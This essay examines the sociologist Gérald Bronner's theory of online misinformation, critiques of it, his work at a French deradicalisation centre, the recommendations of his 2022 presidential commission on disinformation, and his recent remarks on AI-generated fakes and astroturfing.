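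The Facebook data support Bronner better on who these users are. The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook* describes an *Atlantic* analysis of the most active 1% of a random sample of 30,000 users. Of those 300 people, 219 had posted at least 25 public comments in two months, and 68% of the 219 had spread misinformation, posted like spammers or written abusive comments.

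### A few people see most of it

Researchers keep finding this kind of concentration, whatever the exact figure. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10% of users produce more than 90% of political content online. Nir Grinberg and colleagues studied American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 0.1% of them shared nearly 80% of the material from fake news sources, and 1% accounted for 80% of the exposure to it.

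These results strongly support Bronner's claim that motivated minorities look bigger than they are. Surveys of Americans suggest that people do overestimate the size of these minorities. On average, respondents thought 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, while the groups responsible for most harmful content make up 3% to 7% of users.

If false news succeeds because it appeals to features that all human brains share, one would expect most people to consume a good deal of it. They do not, which is awkward for the rest of his theory. His claim about cognitive islands has a similar problem. *The Role of Social Media in Polarizing Canadians*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, estimates that roughly 5–10% of people online live in echo chambers or something like them, while most users meet a wide range of political information. Shared biases may still explain why false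 stories tempt those who see them, but they do not explain why so few people seek them out.

Bronner knows that false news is a minority of what circulates. He told the deputies so, and his commission's report, *Les Lumières à l'ère numérique* (2022), makes the same point. In 2021 he also said that most of the information circulating online still comes from conventional media. His case therefore rests on the harm that a small amount of false news can do, where the evidence is thinnest. *IA générative & mésinformation* (Curien, Biernat and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Académie des technologies, found that nobody had established a massive invasion of falsehood and that the link between seeing disinformation and changing one's attitudes was still poorly understood. The Académie des technologies (2026) has since become more pessimistic and calls toxic information a systemic threat, partly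 because of generative AI.

This evidence does not rule out harm. A small anti-vaccine minority can matter a great deal during an epidemic, and averages over all users can hide a strong effect on a few.

### A burglary without burglars

Boullier's April 2021 essay is the most thorough attack on *Apocalypse cognitive*. He had hoped to find in Bronner a modern representative of methodological individualism, but thinks Bronner has abandoned it by reducing society to individuals, individuals to brains, and brains to a handful of biases unchanged since the Stone Age. Boullier sees little of Boudon's reasoning individuals in the book, and says that brain images showing where something happens do not explain how.

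Boullier also thinks Bronner puts too little blame on the platforms. Bronner writes of a "burglary" of people's attention but, according to Boullier, doesn't identify who commits it. At the end of the 2000s, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter began to sell advertising based on measured reactions, which gave them a reason to promote whatever made people react. Because this change is recent and depended on decisions by particular companies, Boullier doubts that *Homo sapiens* is to blame. He points out that the phrase "available brain time" comes from advertising. Patrick Le Lay, then head of the television channel TF1, said that this was what his company sold to Coca-Cola.

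Boullier studies propagation, meaning how messages circulate and change as they pass between people. He complains that Bronner cites a well-known 2009 study of news cycles only to show that the media have become more alike. The study also introduced a tool for following how phrases change as they spread, which Bronner ignores.

The criticism of the book's treatment of platforms is largely fair. In one passage that Boullier quotes, Bronner describes screens and those who profit from them as mere mediators between the modern market and the ancient brain. He understates what a mediator can do, since a company that ranks posts by reactions will get more anger than one that ranks them by date, even if their users have the same brains. But Boullier is wrong to say that Bronner's only solution is to do nothing. Two months after the essay, Bronner said in his talk that Google's rankings are not politically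 neutral and that governments have a duty to think about them. He suggested slowing the spread of posts that software identifies as false, though he worried about how many true posts would be slowed too. In 2022 he told the deputies that the platforms' business model depends on capturing attention and that their algorithms promote anger. He seems never to have answered Boullier by name, but his position on platforms has moved towards Boullier's.

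The other serious charge is that Bronner treats attention as fixed human nature. Boullier finds it ironic that Bronner, who accused other sociologists of determinism in *Le Danger sociologique*, now treats nearly everything as determined by prehistory. If the causes are that old, politics can do little about them. Bronner replies that people are not bound by these tendencies, and that the brain can also give up a quick pleasure for a longer plan. He wants schools to teach pupils to recognize the situations in which intuition misleads. Masingue likes the book but finds it a bit limited to rely on education alone.

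Boullier goes too far when he says that nobody has ever tested whether cognitive biases are universal. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's experiments on risky choices in 19 countries and obtained most of the original results. However, a bias that people everywhere share cannot explain why some societies are more credulous than others. In 2021, Bronner, Laurent Cordonier and Florian Cafiero published a study of internet users in 22 countries on why conspiracy theories succeed more in some countries than in others. That question only makes sense if social conditions matter a good deal. Bronner has always held in his cognitive sociology that they do, though a reader of *Apocalypse cognitive* could easily forget it.

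## How did he become a public voice on disinformation, and what does he say about AI?

Bronner first reached the public through his books and through regular columns in news magazines such as *Le Point* and *L'Express*. Public bodies began asking for his help after the terrorist attacks of 2015 and 2016, when politicians wanted to know how young people in France came to support jihad. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, listed him among the specialist researchers in its interim report on deradicalisation.

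In *Modéliser et expliquer les radicalisations*, an interview he gave with the physicist Serge Galam, Bronner said he spoke as a specialist in beliefs, not in Islam. But he recognised themes in jihadist ideology that recur in many other movements, such as the approach of the end times, a sense of victimhood and conspiracy theories.

### The centre at Beaumont-en-Véron

In 2016 the government opened France's first deradicalisation centre at Pontourny, in the commune of Beaumont-en-Véron in the Loire valley. It was for people whose behaviour worried the authorities but who faced no charges over it. The government planned similar centres in every region of mainland France.

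The centre never came close to filling its 25 places. According to the Sénat's 2017 report *Les politiques de « déradicalisation » en France*, local officials identified 59 candidates, of whom 17 volunteered. The national counter-terrorism coordination unit then objected to six volunteers and two others dropped out, which left nine. "Volunteered" overstates how freely they chose, because officials put pressure on people to go, as Beunas (2020) explains in *La prière et le drapeau*, a review of a field study of the centre.

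The centre had 27 staff and a programme of up to ten months that combined therapy, civic education, preparation for work and what the managers called "distancing". No resident stayed longer than five months. Three residents formed a group they called the gang of rigorist Salafists, and when one had to leave, the other two left with him. The last resident received a suspended prison sentence in February 2017. The centre then stood empty but still cost €2.5 million a year, and the government soon abandoned it.

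The staff had also disagreed about what their job was. The managers, one of them a former soldier, imposed uniforms, a weekly flag-raising and the national anthem. Many of the youth workers wanted to build trust and encourage critical thinking, and some thought the discipline amounted to mistreatment. According to Beunas, the timetable left so little room for religion that staff ended up chasing residents who prayed, until the centre hired a chaplain.

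Bronner's job was to develop the residents' critical thinking. Le Quotidien du Médecin describes them as prisoners of a "moral monism", which fits his theory that fanatics let one value override all the others. He worked with them for several months and wrote about it in *Déchéance de rationalité* (2019).

It is impossible to say whether his sessions helped, because there were very few residents, none finished the programme, and all were also getting therapy and military discipline. His own theory also gives some reason to doubt that the sessions worked. Bronner argued in *La Pensée extrême* that a fanatic reasons fairly well from premises that nobody can refute. If he is right, lessons in reasoning will not change those premises, though they have a better chance against the conspiracy theories that often accompany them.

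### The president's commission

President Macron wrote to Bronner on 29 September 2021 to ask him to chair a commission, "Les Lumières à l'ère numérique" (Enlightenment in the digital age). Macron cited the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the growth of anti-vaccine movements in France, and predicted that such events were only the first of a long series. He gave Bronner until January 2022 to do four things:

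- summarise what researchers knew about the internet's effects on citizens
- propose measures in education, prevention and regulation, and for taking people who spread hate to court
- propose new common spaces for democratic life online
- analyse the threats to French democracy that come through the internet, and recommend responses

Bronner had 13 colleagues. Jean Garrigues, Annette Wieviorka and Iannis Roder are historians, and Roder also teaches at a school in Saint-Denis. Roland Cayrol and Anne Muxel study political opinion and behaviour. Frédérick Douzet studies the geopolitics of cyberspace, and Rahaf Harfoush studies digital culture. Bertrand Warusfel is a law professor. Laurent Cordonier directed research at the Fondation Descartes, which studies information and public debate. Rudy Reichstadt runs Conspiracy Watch, a news service about conspiracy theories, and Aude Favre exposes fake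 news on YouTube. Rose-Marie Farinella, a former journalist, teaches primary-school pupils to check what they read online. Rachel Khan is a jurist, actress and writer.

None of the Bronner commission's 14 members was a computer scientist or psychologist by profession, which is odd for a commission on algorithms and false beliefs. It partly made up for this by approaching more than a hundred people and organisations, including the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who thinks people are much harder to fool than Bronner does. *Le Monde* and the television channel CNews did not reply.

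The commission used "misinformation" for any false or inaccurate content and "disinformation" for such content made to mislead. Its findings were less alarming than Macron's letter. False content is a minority of what circulates, and people can usually tell it from reliable information. The commission thought online disinformation mostly reveals and worsens problems that society already has, rather than being the main problem itself. For example, Bronner, Cordonier and Florian Cafiero had found in their 22-country study that conspiracy theories are, on average, more widely believed in countries with high unemployment and low trust in institutions. The commission therefore tried to limit the damage, and wrote that eradicating disinformation was neither possible nor desirable.

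Its report has six chapters and 30 recommendations, numbered R1 to R30.

| Chapter | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1. Psychological and social mechanisms | R1: fund more research |
| 2. Algorithms | R2–R7: consider regulating the design of user interfaces; turn off popularity counts and algorithmic ranking by default; moderate influencers more closely; give experts more visibility; reflect scientific consensus; guard against excessive moderation |
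| 3. The economics of fake news | R8–R9: cut off its income from advertising and crowdfunding |
| 4. Foreign interference | R10–R15: study past campaigns against elections; share data; coordinate ministries; have an ethics committee review the army's own influence operations; set up a European crisis mechanism and an OECD working group |
| 5. Law | R16–R23: keep the existing offence of spreading false news; let associations join prosecutions; add civil liability; open a complaints route to the regulator; give researchers access to data; cover false news in European law; set up an independent body of experts; share regulation between platforms, regulators and civil society |
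| 6. Critical thinking and media education | R24–R29: coordinate and extend teaching, in schools and for adults |
| Conclusion | R30: ask an ethics committee to examine virtual worlds |

The commission admitted that nobody knew how much disinformation French people saw online or how it affected them. The platforms hold most of the data needed to find out, so R20 would make them open it to researchers. The European Union's draft Digital Services Act already contained such a duty, and the commission wanted France to make sure that the final terms let researchers study disinformation properly. This is probably its most useful recommendation, because the case for many of the others depends on findings that require this data.

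R8 deals with advertising income. In programmatic advertising, software buys the space, and advertisers often don't know where their adverts appear. A car maker can end up funding a site full of false claims about vaccines. The commission wanted advertisers and their suppliers to use regularly updated lists of sites to avoid or favour. It also suggested that companies with a social responsibility policy might have to commission a yearly audit and publish the address of every site that carried their adverts. The difficulty is that whoever compiles the lists decides which sites lose income. The commission gave NewsGuard, the Global Disinformation Index and Storyzy as examples of list makers, and had consulted people from all three.

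The commission wanted to keep the offence of spreading false news, which dates from 1881, unchanged. Under its recommendation R18, people who posted false news online knowing it to be inaccurate, or who knowingly shared it, would also be liable in civil law for damages to anyone it harmed. Courts would consider the economic loss, the moral harm, how far and fast the story had spread, and how popular its author was online.

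The requirement of bad faith protects people who make honest mistakes, but also most of the people Bronner has spent his career studying, because they believe what they spread. R18 would apply more easily to a cynic who sells fake cures than to a sincere opponent of vaccines with a million followers.

The commission put most of its hope in education. It called for a government unit to coordinate scattered projects and test their teaching materials (R24), a map of the reasoning errors that pupils make most often (R25), and a national campaign (R26). Training would start in primary school and include teachers (R27), school heads and local officials (R28), and adults, including retirees (R29). The commission favored education because it restricts freedom less than any other measure, because France can act without the consent of the big digital companies, and because it turns a worrying situation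 into a chance to train citizens who judge for themselves.

### Bronner's answers to parliament

Bronner defended the report on 2 November 2022 before the culture and education committee of the Assemblée nationale. He told the deputies that media education, which teaches pupils how news and algorithms work, is a different subject from critical thinking. In critical thinking, which he prefers to call methodical thinking, pupils learn when to distrust their own intuition, such as when they mistake a correlation for a cause.

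He wants this teaching to take place in ordinary lessons rather than in a separate course. Teachers would report where their pupils get stuck, experts would look for what those difficulties have in common, and teachers would then practise the relevant skill with their pupils. He spoke of starting in *sixième*, at about age eleven, though the commission had written primary school. He said that the few data on results were fairly encouraging, but that too little of this teaching is evaluated and that it could leave pupils distrusting every source.

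Annie Genevard, a conservative deputy and former teacher, asked how to keep media education neutral. Bronner answered that teacher neutrality was a real issue, but that an error of reasoning is the same error whatever the politics of the person who makes it. That is true of the errors, but teachers still choose the examples, and students will notice if every mistake they study comes from one party.

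Caroline Parmentier of the far-right Rassemblement national made the sharpest attack. She cited a *Le Monde* article that, she said, raised questions about conflicts of interest and lapses in method. She also noted that the surgeon Guy Vallancien, one of the commission's original members, had resigned. But she mainly asked who decides what counts as a conspiracy theory, and whether the label simply let Bronner's camp claim reason for itself.

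Bronner replied that he assesses the argument offered as proof of a plot, not whether the plot is real, and that he did not want a ministry of truth. He added that her party's supporters rank first for sharing false information in every survey. The minutes record no answer about conflicts of interest or Vallancien, though he was short of time and had offered to answer further questions by email.

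His answer is adequate for a sociologist but less so for the commission's chairman. A court applying R18 would have to decide whether a story was false. Under R22, platforms could send disputed stories to an independent body of experts and promise to follow its opinion. Another deputy, Stéphane Lenormand, asked whether such a body might threaten freedom of expression, and Bronner does not seem to have answered him directly either. French courts have judged false news for well over a century, so these recommendations do not amount to a ministry of truth, but Parmentier's question deserved a fuller reply.

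Asked about online hate at the hearing, Bronner said that the report had not dealt with it and that he was not competent to discuss it, although Macron had asked for proposals on the subject. The commission also did little with the request for new democratic spaces. The report's conclusion praises Wikipedia and Taiwan's online public consultations, but none of the 30 recommendations would create anything similar.

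There is little sign of a direct effect on policy. Nobody at the hearing named a recommendation that the government had carried out, and the conservative deputy Alexandre Portier complained that the 2023 research budget contained nothing for R1. The government chose physical exercise as the official national cause for 2024 and mental health for 2025, rather than critical thinking.

Data access has progressed furthest. The final Digital Services Act, from October 2022, requires very large platforms to open data to approved researchers. That duty was already in the draft, so the commission deserves little credit for it. Its report may have mattered more as a source for other people's work. Isabelle Rauch, who chaired the hearing, expected the report to inform a short parliamentary inquiry into media education.

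### Free lectures and a book about reality

Bronner has since taken on a small part of the commission's programme himself. In early 2025 he launched free lectures on critical thinking at the Sorbonne, open to everyone. They fit R29 and his remark to the deputies that older people share more false information than children do. But people who spend an evening at a lecture on critical thinking are probably not the lazy thinkers who worry him most.

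*À l'assaut du réel*, published on 27 August 2025, describes people who demand that the world adapt to their wishes, whereas Bronner's earlier books described people who were mistaken about the world. According to the publisher's *Après la post-vérité*, he traces this demand to a permanent human trait that makes us "magician monkeys", and argues that new ideologies and technologies have given it unusual force.

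He sets out the argument in *Are modern uncertainties fragmenting our shared sense of reality?*, a January 2026 interview in Polytechnique Insights. People used to share a hope for a better future, he says. As that hope faded, they turned to the present and to themselves, and began to ask who they were and who they could have become. The next step is to treat their own feelings as a standard of truth that other people must accept.

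His evidence for the first part includes the declining use of the word "progress" in books since the 1960s, and an Ipsos survey in 50 countries in which 62% agreed that only the present matters and the future can take care of itself. Neither is very strong evidence, because writers may have replaced "progress" with words such as "innovation", and people can agree with such a slogan while still paying into a pension.

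For the second part, he describes groups that take the tendency to extremes. "Shifters", mostly girls, say they can mentally project themselves into imaginary universes. "Therians" identify as wholly or partly non-human. *Hikikomori*, a Japanese term, are young people, mostly boys, who stop leaving their bedrooms. Bronner does not expect everyone to go to these extremes. He says he studies radical cases to find the limits of something that usually takes milder forms, much as he once studied fanatics to understand ordinary belief.

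The *hikikomori* are an awkward example, because they seem to have lost their desires rather than imposed them on anyone. When the interviewer raised a similar objection about the shifters, Bronner answered that desire can also weaken until people prefer to avoid reality. But a theory that counts both too much desire and too little as an assault on reality is hard to refute. He is more convincing when he says that the *hikikomori* ritualise their days to make tomorrow resemble today, and so reduce uncertainty. This takes him back to the subject of his doctoral thesis.

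*Nouvelles manières d’accommoder le réel*, a review on the website of the philosopher Roger-Pol Droit, praises the book's mass of material but calls it sprawling.

### Synthetic images, fake accounts and robots

Generative AI came too late for the commission to examine. Its members did warn about fake images and videos that are almost impossible to tell from real ones, but the future technology they worried about was the metaverse, the immersive virtual world that Facebook's owner had just announced. Deputies were still asking about it at the hearing, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bronner was doubtful, and said it might not work at all or interest anyone.

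In his October 2025 talk, which the Institut Louis Bachelier summarised, he spoke more directly about AI. He said it is getting harder to tell reality from artificially produced images and videos. He also discussed astroturfing, in which fake accounts imitate a popular movement to manipulate opinion. People used to run these accounts, but AI systems increasingly do, and he thinks such campaigns help to polarise democracies. The summary gives no figures for how many accounts AI runs or how many people they influence.

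If he is right, part of his older theory needs changing. He had attributed the success of fringe ideas online to the motivation of believers, who post far more than everyone else. Software can post as much without motivated believers, so a government or a company could buy the same visibility for an idea that hardly anyone holds. But AI also makes it easier to reply. A physicist who would not spend a weekend answering forty flat-Earth arguments could have a chatbot draft the answers in a minute. Bronner seems to have said much less about this use of AI.

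In *À l'assaut du réel* he goes further and describes a digital world in which robots increasingly talk to robots. He thinks this could lead to what he calls a terminal stage in the corruption of reality. According to *Nouvelles manières d’accommoder le réel*, one of his early signs is a set of flawless-looking scientific reports, written by ChatGPT, on the benefits of drugs that do not exist. These reports show how easily anyone can now fake a study, but not that doctors or patients have believed one, which his argument would need.

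All of this comes from his fear that people will stop agreeing on basic facts. In the 2025 talk he said that no human problem can be solved without such agreement, and that people may go on living in the same society but not quite in the same world. He had told the deputies almost the same thing in 2022, with social media and the pandemic in mind, so AI has added to his existing worry more than it has changed his mind. In the January 2026 interview he mentioned AI only in passing, as a technology that profoundly disrupts who we are and how we see the world.

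In his known statements on AI, he takes no position on whether people can keep control of very advanced systems, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. He comes closest when he criticises transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. He objects that the most radical of them want to project their own egos across the universe, which is a criticism of their aims rather than a view about what machines might do.
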